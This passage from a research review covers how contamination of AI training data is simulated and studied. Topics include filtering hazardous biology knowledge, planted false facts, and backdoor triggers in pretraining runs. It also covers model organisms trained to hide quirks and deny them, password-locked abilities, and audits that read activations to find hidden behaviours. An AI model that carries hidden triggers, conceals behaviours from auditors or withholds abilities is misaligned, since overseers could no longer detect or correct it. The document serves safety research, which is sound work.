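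The result may be compatible with the slow relearning in *Deep Ignorance*, because the amounts of text differ. Roland and colleagues added late in training the text that the other models had received early. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter removed about 35 million pretraining documents, many of them irrelevant, and the retraining set contained 24,453. That set may not have contained enough of the missing material, so its failure to restore the knowledge doesn't show that late training is ineffective.

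Removing only part of a subject has surprisingly little effect. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, their filter missed the unlabelled specialist text, and the filtered models still reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on subjects they were not supposed to know. Researchers who halve the amount of dangerous text in a simulation should therefore not expect to halve the model's knowledge.

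### False biology that failed to mislead

O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a model false information about biothreats would protect it better than ignorance alone. An earlier demonstration at Anthropic had successfully used synthetic documents for a similar purpose. O'Brien's team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two ways. One version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with plausible but wrong ones, and the other filled the papers with irrelevant school-level cell biology. The team then mixed the rewritten papers into the mid-training data.

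The false documents made the models slightly slower to relearn the subject, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but did not clearly improve on filtering alone. On other tests, the documents raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them. Fine-tuning filtered models on the documents also often increased the models' measured knowledge.

The researchers suspect that the documents implanted no coherent false belief, because Claude rewrote each paper separately and one might give a protein a false function that the next contradicts. SDF documents avoid this by sharing one description. In *Believe It or Not*, greater consistency strengthened belief.

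Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, provides a more controlled test of coherence. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave it a 59.0% share. When all the errors followed one false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model did not favour the correct solution.

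This is only modest support for the coherence explanation. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors, and with a different false rule the correct solution still had a 55.6% share. Coherence can't be the only factor in whether a model adopts a falsehood.

Another likely reason for the failure is that there was too little text about each claim. SDF takes thousands of documents about a single claim, whereas the roughly 24,000 papers here covered a whole field. Most individual falsehoods probably appeared only a few times, and would have been too rare even if they had all agreed with one another.

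Neither explanation accounts for the higher scores, since contradictory documents should not teach a model facts it doesn't already know. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that text full of biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing. The rewriting may also have left some true information in place, because the instructions for the first version were to preserve common knowledge.

The test was also badly suited to detecting false beliefs. A false belief lowers a multiple-choice score only if it leads the model to one of the wrong options, and Claude did not write its falsehoods to match them, so a model that was already guessing would usually keep guessing. To test the coherence explanation properly, researchers could plant the same number of documents per claim, written either from one shared description or separately, and then ask open questions about the claims. The existing result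 is good evidence against this recipe but weak evidence against SDF in general.

### More precise filters and removable knowledge

Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained medium-sized models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because they count only points above the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored not far above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove.

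They also found that a classifier's results on synthetic documents poorly predicted its results on real ones. They had tested their classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by Claude, and the best performer used a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they added that classifier as a second check on real pretraining data, the filter got worse, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering.

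Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless page may contain a few hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, again using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the more effective version, they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than dropping whole documents did.

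Other methods let the model train on the dangerous text but confine what it learns to parts that developers can delete. Roland and colleagues added a small module for each subject to every layer. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module, but updated the shared weights only half the time. Deleting the module then worked about as well as filtering, and better when half the labels were missing. The appeal, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, is that a developer could offer versions with and without virology from one training run. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

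*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", the specialised subnetworks that some models switch between. The original experts already contain some of this knowledge, and the method relies on it decaying as those experts train on general text. Retraining would show whether the knowledge had decayed or only become harder to detect, as with circuit breaking.

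### Does the effect grow with model size?

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size, at least up to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford trained filtered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared each with unfiltered models trained with less compute. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

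The underlying differences in prediction error are smaller than these ratios suggest, because error falls slowly as compute grows. If error were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 7,000-fold reduction in compute would raise error by 56%, and a 30-fold reduction would raise it by 19%.

Roland and colleagues also found that the gap widened with model size. They suggest that small models improve on a specialist subject mostly by learning general language, which filtering doesn't remove, while larger models gain more from the subject's own facts and so lose more when those are missing. If so, a filtering experiment on a small model will tend to understate what the removed documents contribute to a large model.

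The evidence on whether filtered models resist retraining is less consistent. Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same sample of about 500,000 tokens, and larger filtered models recovered less of the missing ability. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing the filtering took about 100,000 tokens of retraining even as models grew ninefold, so the amount shrank as a share of pretraining. Roland and colleagues' unfiltered models were harder to match because they had trained on the same kind of specialist text that the test used.

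None of the models with a published size had more than 6.9 billion parameters. A much larger model might infer some of the missing material from the science that remains. Developers could test this, but according to Fortune (2025), they reveal little about their pretraining. OpenAI has said, however, that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its open-weight model.

Filtering may also work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them pretrained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to answer harmful requests, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can learn to respond harmfully from almost anything. This would fit Tice and colleagues' finding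 that documents about misaligned AIs, spread throughout pretraining, left a model better behaved after post-training.

### Shortcuts and open books

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, better than either filtered model in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The second row of the earlier table excludes those 405. In a stricter test, the researchers showed the models no options and compared the probability each model gave to each answer. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, and the filtered ones scored about the same as guessing.

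A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer exam questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that their term list flagged. Both models' scores rose by about two points and the gap stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

Even a clean WMDP score measures factual recall, not the practical skill needed to cause harm. Studies that use medicine are even less direct evidence about dangerous knowledge. Medical text is common on the web, and Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 20% of all tokens, so their results may not carry over to a rare and specialised subject.

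Knowledge in the prompt can also replace knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. A closed-book test suits a contamination study because it measures what pretraining put into the weights. It is much less informative about what the same model could do with a search engine, although, as the researchers point out, a person could use that search engine without the model.

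## Whether fine-tuned model organisms resemble naturally trained models inside

Circuit breaking showed that a model can store information that doesn't appear in its behaviour. This is a problem for researchers who use fine-tuned models to learn what goes on inside naturally trained ones.

Much of that research is about auditing. A developer may want to know whether a model has a hidden behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests, that it would deny if asked. Interpretability tools might reveal the behaviour by reading the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. To test such a tool, researchers build a model organism with a hidden behaviour they already know, then check whether an investigator who hasn't been told about the behaviour can find it with the tool.

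In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained half on synthetic documents and half on example conversations, then trained all of them not to confess to the behaviour. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could use only ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

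Such a test is informative only if the network stores the planted behaviour much as it would store one learned in ordinary training. If fine-tuning makes the behaviour stand out, a tool may do well on model organisms but fail on the models developers want to audit.

### What the first few tokens reveal

Narrow fine-tuning often does make the behaviour stand out, as Julian Minder and colleagues showed in October 2025 in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts through SDF, six had learned to misbehave generally from bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six had learned to hint at a secret word in a game. The last had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, through subliminal learning.

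The researchers ran each organism and its original model on the openings of 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activation in the middle layer from the organism's, and averaged the result:

δⱼ = average over all texts of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the original model's activation at token j and h′ⱼ is the model organism's. The first few words of a random web page are rarely about cake or cats, so if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles the subject it was fine-tuned on, δ should contain almost nothing about that subject.

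δ contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning data. The researchers turned δ into words with a technique called Patchscope. They inserted it at the end of a prompt of repeated words, which leads the model to output whatever word the inserted activation represents. Depending on the model and the type of organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The researchers also added an amplified δ to the organisms' activations while the organisms answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false baking advice began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

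They then gave these results to an investigating agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to the organism and the original model. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts, the agent had to identify only their general subject to get a 2, but had to identify particular facts to get a higher grade.

| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
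|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces were strong enough to be detectable despite the effects of post-training. For five false facts in each of two models, the researchers subtracted the pretrained model's activations instead, so that δ also reflected everything post-training had changed. The agent did about as well as before.

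Researchers still validate new tools on organisms of this kind. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared dictionary of internal features for the original and fine-tuned models, designed to pick out the features that fine-tuning changed. Across ten organisms of the same four types, the method found features that could strengthen or suppress the planted behaviour, and it performed as well as subtracting one model's activations from the other's. But since subtraction already works on these organisms, this is weak evidence that the method would find a behaviour learned in broad training.

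### A form of overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. When every document in a synthetic corpus is about baking, a model can predict the corpus slightly better by giving baking-related words a higher probability from the first token of any text. In pretraining, the same bias would make its predictions worse on almost all the other text.

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ back to the original model's value and left everything else alone:

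h̃ = P · h + (I − P) · h′, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P extracts the part of an activation that lies along δ, and I − P extracts the rest. If the traces are overfitting, restoring the original model's activations along δ should make the organism worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary web text. Both happened in a Qwen model and a Llama model. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse, but predictions of web text did not improve. The web text result is hard to interpret because fine-tuning had moved this model's activations so far from the original that restoring them along almost any direction was disruptive.

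LoRA did not cause the traces. They were slightly stronger when the researchers repeated some of the SDF training, updating all the weights.

They also looked for traces of much broader training by comparing the pretrained and chat versions of three models, and found almost none. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", which appeared at a single token position in Qwen3 1.7B and may have nothing to do with chat training. Three models trained on images and instructions from a single field, such as biomedicine, fell in between, with weak traces that the agent could sometimes use.

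This makes narrow training the likely cause of the traces. Chat training lacks them, but it also has no single subject for the method to detect, so a particular habit might still be detectable if a model learned it as a small part of broad training. To find out, researchers would have to train the same habit into one model through narrow fine-tuning and into another as a small part of broad training.

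### Diluting the planted text

Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data is an obvious remedy for overfitting. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with varying numbers of web pages. Even one page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Slocum and colleagues' main SDF recipe also uses equal numbers, so the models in *Believe It or Not* probably have weaker traces than organisms trained on synthetic documents alone.

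Dilution can also weaken the planted belief. This weakening was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, which lost its traces at one page per ten documents but also became less likely to endorse the false facts. Using fewer synthetic documents had the same trade-off. It is therefore unclear how much dilution makes a model store a belief more naturally and how much it just weakens the belief.

When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the bad-advice data, the traces became weaker, but the models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The topic of the advice affected how often they did so much more than the mixing did. Emergent misalignment therefore does not require training on bad advice alone, although such training makes it easier to detect.

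Narrow training also shows in how organisms describe themselves. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* asked GPT-4.1 and several fine-tuned versions of it the same questions 20 times each. When told to say who it was, the original always gave compatible answers, but a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler, but it was equally likely to name him when a user asked "Who am I?" Hitler seems more like a subject this version brings up everywhere than a persona it has adopted. In a small trial with two politically slanted organisms, mixing innocuous data into the training made their answers as consistent as the original model's.

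### The same quirk planted in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison to address the question that the chat-training result leaves open. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military topics came up. They built 61 organisms from two models of about 1 billion parameters, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

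Six of the seven training methods took a finished model and trained it further, using synthetic documents, example conversations or preference training, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, repeated OLMo's original preference-training stage with part of the data altered to fit the quirk. This was possible because OLMo's developers have published its training data. The result approximates a model that picked up the quirk during its normal development.

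A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, whatever the training method. The researchers therefore adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the organisms with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the organism trained with the realistic method. *AuditBench* had also compared training methods, but without matching how often the quirks appeared.

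They also made 96 organisms by distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on answers written by another (the teacher). Most of the teachers were organisms from the main set. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, to rule out subliminal learning.

The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The figures are averages over quirks and base models.

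| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, altered original preference data only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a teacher given extra preference training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from a teacher trained on the altered original data | 4.8% |

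The realistic method produced the least or second least readable organism in nearly every comparison that used activation oracles or steering. But with the logit lens, which converts activations directly into words, its Italian-food organism was more readable than some made by other methods. The ranking of the other six methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Chance is unlikely to explain this variation, because retraining the baking organisms with the data in a different order made little difference, although the researchers did not repeat this check for the other quirks.

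Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing made the quirk much harder to identify in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found that even a little mixing weakened the traces of fine-tuning, but the belief itself also weakened as they added web pages, which may explain some of the effect. The two studies also used different tools, and the later study's logit lens results lean towards weaker traces after mixing.

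The source of the training data also affected the results. The submarine quirk generally became harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues replaced its training data with newly generated synthetic examples, although the models showed the quirk as often as before.

*AuditBench* shows that, in a much larger model, the choice of training method can give a misleading impression of how useful a tool is. Giving the agent tools that read or alter activations raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of organisms trained on synthetic documents, but made almost no difference on the corresponding organisms trained on example conversations.

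### Why harder to read does not mean more natural

Distilled organisms are the hardest to interpret, but they learn their quirk by copying the answers of a model in which it was planted, and no natural pretraining run does this. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled organisms avoid the unnatural style of the original fine-tuning data because those answers are in the teacher model's usual style. This is a good reason to include them as difficult test cases, but showing that they are realistic would require a comparison with a model that acquired the same quirk naturally. Nobody has such a model in which the behaviour is both hidden and known to researchers.

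The method that alters the original preference data is closer to normal development, but it changes only one stage of post-training. The researchers expect a quirk planted earlier in training to be harder to find, because its training signal would be more spread out and more entangled with everything else the model learns. This is plausible but untested. Their models may also be too small to show the deceptive behaviours that auditors worry about most.

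Most of the successes in both studies also depended on comparing the organism with the original model, and the tools usually did much worse without it. When contamination happens during pretraining, there is no clean finished model to subtract. An auditor could use a checkpoint from before the planted text appeared in training, but the difference would then include everything else the model had learned since. Finding an SDF belief by subtraction is therefore easier than finding the same belief in a model that learned it in pretraining.

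Fine-tuning may make a planted quirk harder to find if it damages the model. *How to train your model organism* retested 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on the ones that had kept more of their general ability, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and their MMLU scores. A tool's poor result may therefore come from the damage.

The same paper describes organisms with almost no readable traces, even though their training was narrow and included no unrelated conversations. These were Llama 3.1 8B models trained on medical questions to give answers biased by a patient's sex, age or race. Every recipe without mixing scored at least 0.989, where 1 means that δ contains no words related to the training objective. One possible reason is that these models were trained only on the choice of answer, whereas SDF trains a model on every word of every document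 and so rewards it for predicting the subject from the start.

Mixing in chat data made the medical organisms' reasoning look less like the original's in all six comparisons, partly because the organisms picked up the formatting of the added conversations. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while keeping the planted behaviour, but this advice addresses a problem that the medical organisms didn't have.

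The relationship between general ability and readability depended on the bias. Among the race-bias organisms, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those with higher medical accuracy, but among the sex-bias organisms, it revealed less in those with better chat ability. Researchers therefore can't adjust an audit result by a fixed amount to account for how damaged an organism is.

The paper's own remedy is to blend the trained weights back towards the original:

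W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

In one age-bias organism, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent, and lower values of q brought the model's accuracy and reasoning closer to the original model's. Using closeness to the original as a measure of realism, as this comparison does, makes sense for a small change made after training. It makes less sense for pretraining contamination, because the contaminated text would have helped shape the original itself.

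### The case for narrow fine-tuning

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, anticipated much of this criticism. They describe an informal analysis of models trained on false facts, in which the logit lens showed signs of the facts in the activations before anyone had asked about them. They also warn that narrow training leaves behaviour outside its subject unconstrained, and suspect that what it teaches is more fragile. But they give three reasons such experiments can still be useful.

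The first is that some deployed systems are themselves narrowly fine-tuned. Their example is OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers train and deploy their own versions of a model. A model organism made the same way closely matches such a system, and an auditor who also has the original model can use the readable traces. One commenter argued further that every training method except pretraining on web text is narrow. The reply was that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still. Minder and colleagues' later results support that reply, since real chat training left almost no traces. The argument therefore justifies using organisms to study customised models, but not to study what a model learned from the web.

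The second reason is that theory can sometimes show a finding isn't specific to fine-tuning. Cloud and Slocum cite a mathematical argument that subliminal learning should occur in any kind of training if certain conditions hold. With such an argument, a small experiment can support a broad conclusion that the effect occurs, but it may not predict the effect's size. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the size depended heavily on how much clean data accompanied the planted examples. No comparable theory predicts how easily a behaviour can be read from a network's internals, and the large differences between training methods in *The Model Organism Lottery* suggest that researchers can't assume this will stay the same from one method to another.

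Their third reason is that future misaligned models may share the odd features of organisms. A model that was secretly planning against its developers might represent those plans even during unrelated tasks, much as the baking models represented cake. If so, tools that work on organisms with strong traces might work on it too. Neither study can rule this out, because neither examined a model that had become misaligned naturally. This possibility is a reason to include organisms with strong traces in a test suite, alongside others with weak traces, but not to treat a tool's success on the strong ones as an estimate of its success on a real model.

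One small experiment has tested whether fine-tuned behavior is more fragile than behavior trained from scratch. An earlier study had fine-tuned models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then measured how few examples would restore the ability. In a comment on Cloud and Slocum's article, one of that study's researchers reported that in a toy experiment, the fine-tuned version was more fragile. The researcher's best guess was that the study had underestimated the number of examples needed by a factor of 2 to 10, though the toy task was too simple to give much confidence in that range.

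## How to check a simulation against pretraining itself

The toy experiment on password-protected abilities trained the same behaviour both by fine-tuning and from scratch. Researchers rarely do this with larger language models because of the cost. They can reduce the cost by putting many experiments into one pretraining run, or by using models that others have already pretrained on planted text.

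### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They trained it on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Together, the experiments altered 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. Training took 15 days on eight processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that costs about $5,800, or under $600 per experiment.

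The comparison model needed little new training, because the Allen Institute for AI had already trained and released OLMo 2 1B. Bordt and Pawelczyk started their own model from the same initial weights and trained it on the same batches of text, apart from the altered material. The original run was much longer, so they took its checkpoint after 90,000 updates and trained it for another 10,000 while lowering the learning rate to zero, as they did with their own model.

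Five of the experiments repeated earlier work, and all five reproduced the main findings. Leaked benchmark questions raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point when they appeared four times in the training data, and by 19 points when they appeared 144 times. Two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors also worked in the same model, each with its own trigger. Examples of the prompt-repeating backdoor made up 0.1% of the training data, and examples of the gibberish backdoor made up 0.01%. But Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the backdoors straight after pretraining, so they did not test the earlier finding that both survive post-training.

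One replication directly checks a fine-tuning result. An earlier study fine-tuned models on conversations ending in canaries, which are strings planted to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. Canaries made of rare tokens revealed the most, followed by tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and then random tokens. Bordt and Pawelczyk found the same order in pretraining, using different conversations. The fine-tuning study would therefore have predicted this order correctly, though this doesn't show that it would have predicted how large the differences between canaries are.

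Another experiment measured how much text a model needs to learn a fact in pretraining. Every 1,000 updates, an algorithm checked the probability that the model gave to facts from four invented texts, then added more or fewer paraphrases to keep that probability near a rising target. By the end, the model had trained on 26 million tokens of paraphrases, or about 6.5 million per text, and answered 25% of questions about the texts correctly. SDF beliefs begin to appear in finished models after 1 to 5 million tokens, but the models and tests differ too much to conclude that the two methods need similar amounts of text. Researchers could use the same algorithm with both methods to find out how much text each needs to reach the same level of belief. This would be more informative than comparing effects at a fixed amount of text if one method has already reached its maximum.

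### Checking whether the experiments interfere

Sharing a run is valid only if the experiments don't affect each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each one's outcome has the same distribution whether or not the others are in the run. To check this cheaply, they continued training an OLMo checkpoint for 100 updates, with about 1% of the data replaced by one experiment's material, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and calculated

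Δᵢⱼ = outcome i with experiment j's material − outcome i without any planted material

Δ measures an experiment's effect on its own outcome when i and j are the same, and interference between experiments when they differ. To decide which values of Δ exceeded chance, the researchers recorded how much each outcome fluctuated over 2,000 updates of ordinary training.

They first tried the method on benchmarks they expected to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, so the method can detect interference. They found none between the experiments in this model or in OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

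The method assumes that a short stretch of continued pretraining reveals what would happen in a full run. It therefore can't validate continued pretraining as a proxy, but its results can help to do so because most of the experiments also have a result from the full run. On one-step mathematics problems, continued pretraining with about 2 million tokens of practice problems raised accuracy by 45 points. In the full run, 180 million tokens raised it by 60 points, to almost 100%. Continued pretraining correctly predicted the direction, but it produced three quarters of the effect with about 1% of the text, probably because the exposure was dense and the model was tested immediately afterwards. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not make this comparison. Extending it to the other experiments would show whether continued pretraining also ranks effects correctly.

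Effect sizes in the short test depended on the model. The gain in mathematics fell to 18 points at 7 billion parameters and 8 points at 13 billion, because the larger models could already solve most of the problems.

Continued pretraining could not be used to check one experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose 1,000 passages that the original model could complete word for word, and removed every exact copy from the new model's training data. The new model still completed 74.4% of them. Removing a passage for 100 updates can't show the effect of never training on it if the checkpoint has already trained on it many times. The same limitation applies to any question about text that a model has never seen, including the effect of filtering out dangerous knowledge.

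### Hubble's paired models

Wei and colleagues released the *Hubble* models in October 2025. The models come in pairs, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with planted book passages, biographies and test questions. The main set has eight models, with one pair for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters) and corpus length (100 or 500 billion tokens).

Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many copies of each text to plant, from zero to 256. They point out that without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was repeated or because it was simple. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. They also tested whether the three categories of planted text interfered with one another, more directly than Bordt and Pawelczyk did, by pretraining three further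 models on only one category each. The results matched those of the model trained on all three.

The pairs also help show whether memorisation depends on the number of copies or on their share of the corpus. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly all tests when the corpus was five times as long. Larger *Hubble* models memorised texts from fewer copies, so increases in model size and corpus size could offset each other, as they may have done in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. But memorising a passage is different from learning a backdoor, so these results don't show that a larger corpus dilutes backdoors.

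The planted texts and both models in each *Hubble* pair are public, so using them to test a proxy would require no new training beyond fine-tuning. A researcher could fine-tune the ordinary model on the same biographies, with the same number of copies, and compare it with the model that was pretrained on them. This would test how well fine-tuning predicts memorisation, but not whether it predicts the effects of false claims that the rest of the corpus contradicts.

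### Harmless plants in the Apertus models

Both projects used models much smaller than those most people use. Zhang and colleagues urged developers to plant harmless backdoors, which would add almost nothing to the cost of a production run.

A Swiss project led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich has done the planting. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's open models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. The table shows most of what the project planted.

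| Planted material | Amount |
|---|---|
| False facts about Pokémon | 50 documents per fact, as fan-site posts, conversations and dense paragraphs |
| A trigger that should make the model reply in German | 50 conversations, each included twice |
| Accounts of 100 fictional events | 15 documents per event, some held out and the others repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times |
| Passages from out-of-copyright books | 1 to 128 copies |

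The researchers chose harmless behaviours that later training could easily overwrite. The false facts compete with correct information elsewhere in the corpus, which makes them closer to real misinformation than invented facts are.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the models could not reproduce planted book passages word for word even after 128 exposures. This is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining, because they used Goldfish loss, a method designed to prevent such copying. It leaves about 2% of tokens out of training, selected based on the preceding 50 tokens, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps. Nobody seems to have published results for the false Pokémon facts or the German trigger. The planted documents, final models and intermediate checkpoints are public, so anyone with enough computing power to run the models could test both.

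The trigger may well have failed. One hundred exposures would be too few even for the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' much shorter runs. The developers used the planted conversations only in the early stages of training, which for the larger model covered about 8.8 trillion tokens. If training included all 100, one appeared about every 88 billion tokens, and another 6 trillion tokens of training followed. The actual number is uncertain because training did not necessarily use all the data prepared for each stage.

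A working trigger would be strong evidence that very sparse contamination can survive production-scale training. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because the number of exposures may have been too low, the model may have forgotten the backdoor, or post-training may have suppressed it. Planting separate triggers at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 exposures would make a failure more informative, and testing saved checkpoints could show whether a failed trigger had worked earlier in training.

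A production run also has no clean copy to compare against. Developers can partly make up for this by writing twice as many false facts as they need and choosing at random which half to plant. If the model asserts the planted facts more often than the others, the planted text is the likely cause. This works for separate facts, but not for a change in the model's general character.

### Counting real false claims

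Researchers can also study false claims that were already on the web by counting how often a claim appears in an open corpus and testing whether the model repeats it or relies on it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* showed that such counts predict recall of true facts well. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a searchable index of the Apertus pretraining data and demonstrates it with searches for derogatory language and for material that could help someone make indiscriminate weapons.

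For false claims, a correlation between frequency and belief would be hard to interpret. People are more likely to repeat plausible falsehoods, and models adopt them more easily, so plausibility alone could produce the correlation. Searches would also pick up corrections. A search for "183" and "arson" would find both the false posts about the Australian bushfires and the police figures that contradict them. Searching for exact wording would miss paraphrases, while a broader search would need a person or another model to judge whether each page endorses the claim.

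A model can also produce text that it never saw in that form. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed most of the passages that had been removed from its training data, many of which were probably variants of standard licences and other boilerplate. So even if a claim appears in both the corpus and the model's answers, the model may not have learned it from those pages.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems when a developer has shuffled the corpus and saved frequent checkpoints. Shuffling randomizes when each page appears in training. If a claim's probability jumps just after the model trains on a page containing it, and similar claims absent from that part of training show no such jump, this is evidence that the page caused the increase. This comparison measures the immediate effect of one exposure, most of which may disappear before training ends. Observational checks are most useful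 for choosing realistic claims and frequencies for an experiment.

### A proposed matched experiment

None of these designs exposes the same kind of model to the same documents through every method that contamination studies use. The experiment proposed here would do that, using a model the size of Bordt and Pawelczyk's.

| Method | Starting point | Where the planted documents go |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | Random weights | Scattered through 210 billion tokens |
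| Continued pretraining | Clean checkpoint after 189 billion tokens | Scattered through the last 21 billion tokens |
| Full fine-tuning | Clean pretrained model | Alone, in one pass |
| LoRA | Clean pretrained model | Alone, in one pass |

All the models would then go through the same post-training and be tested before and after it. Comparing the first two rows would show the effect of late, denser exposure. Comparing continued pretraining with full fine-tuning would show the effect of removing ordinary text and starting a new learning-rate schedule, and comparing the last two rows would show the effect of LoRA. Since many studies train a model that has already been through post-training, another version of the experiment could also start from such a model.

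The planted documents could cover 60 false claims on unrelated subjects, ranging from invented events to claims that the corpus contradicts. Each claim would be randomly assigned to appear in 0, 250, 2,000 or 10,000 documents, with 15 claims at each count. At 500 tokens per document, the planted documents would total about 92 million tokens, or 0.04% of the full corpus. The same runs could also include a simple backdoor and a harder one, with a separate trigger for each document count.

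The experiment should also vary the corpus length, so that count and rate don't always change together. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a poisoning attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. It concludes that the rate of poisoned data matters rather than the count, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for their backdoors. However, both counts might have been more than enough for the attack to work. Repeating the pretraining runs on a quarter of the corpus with the same planted documents would quadruple the rate without changing the count.

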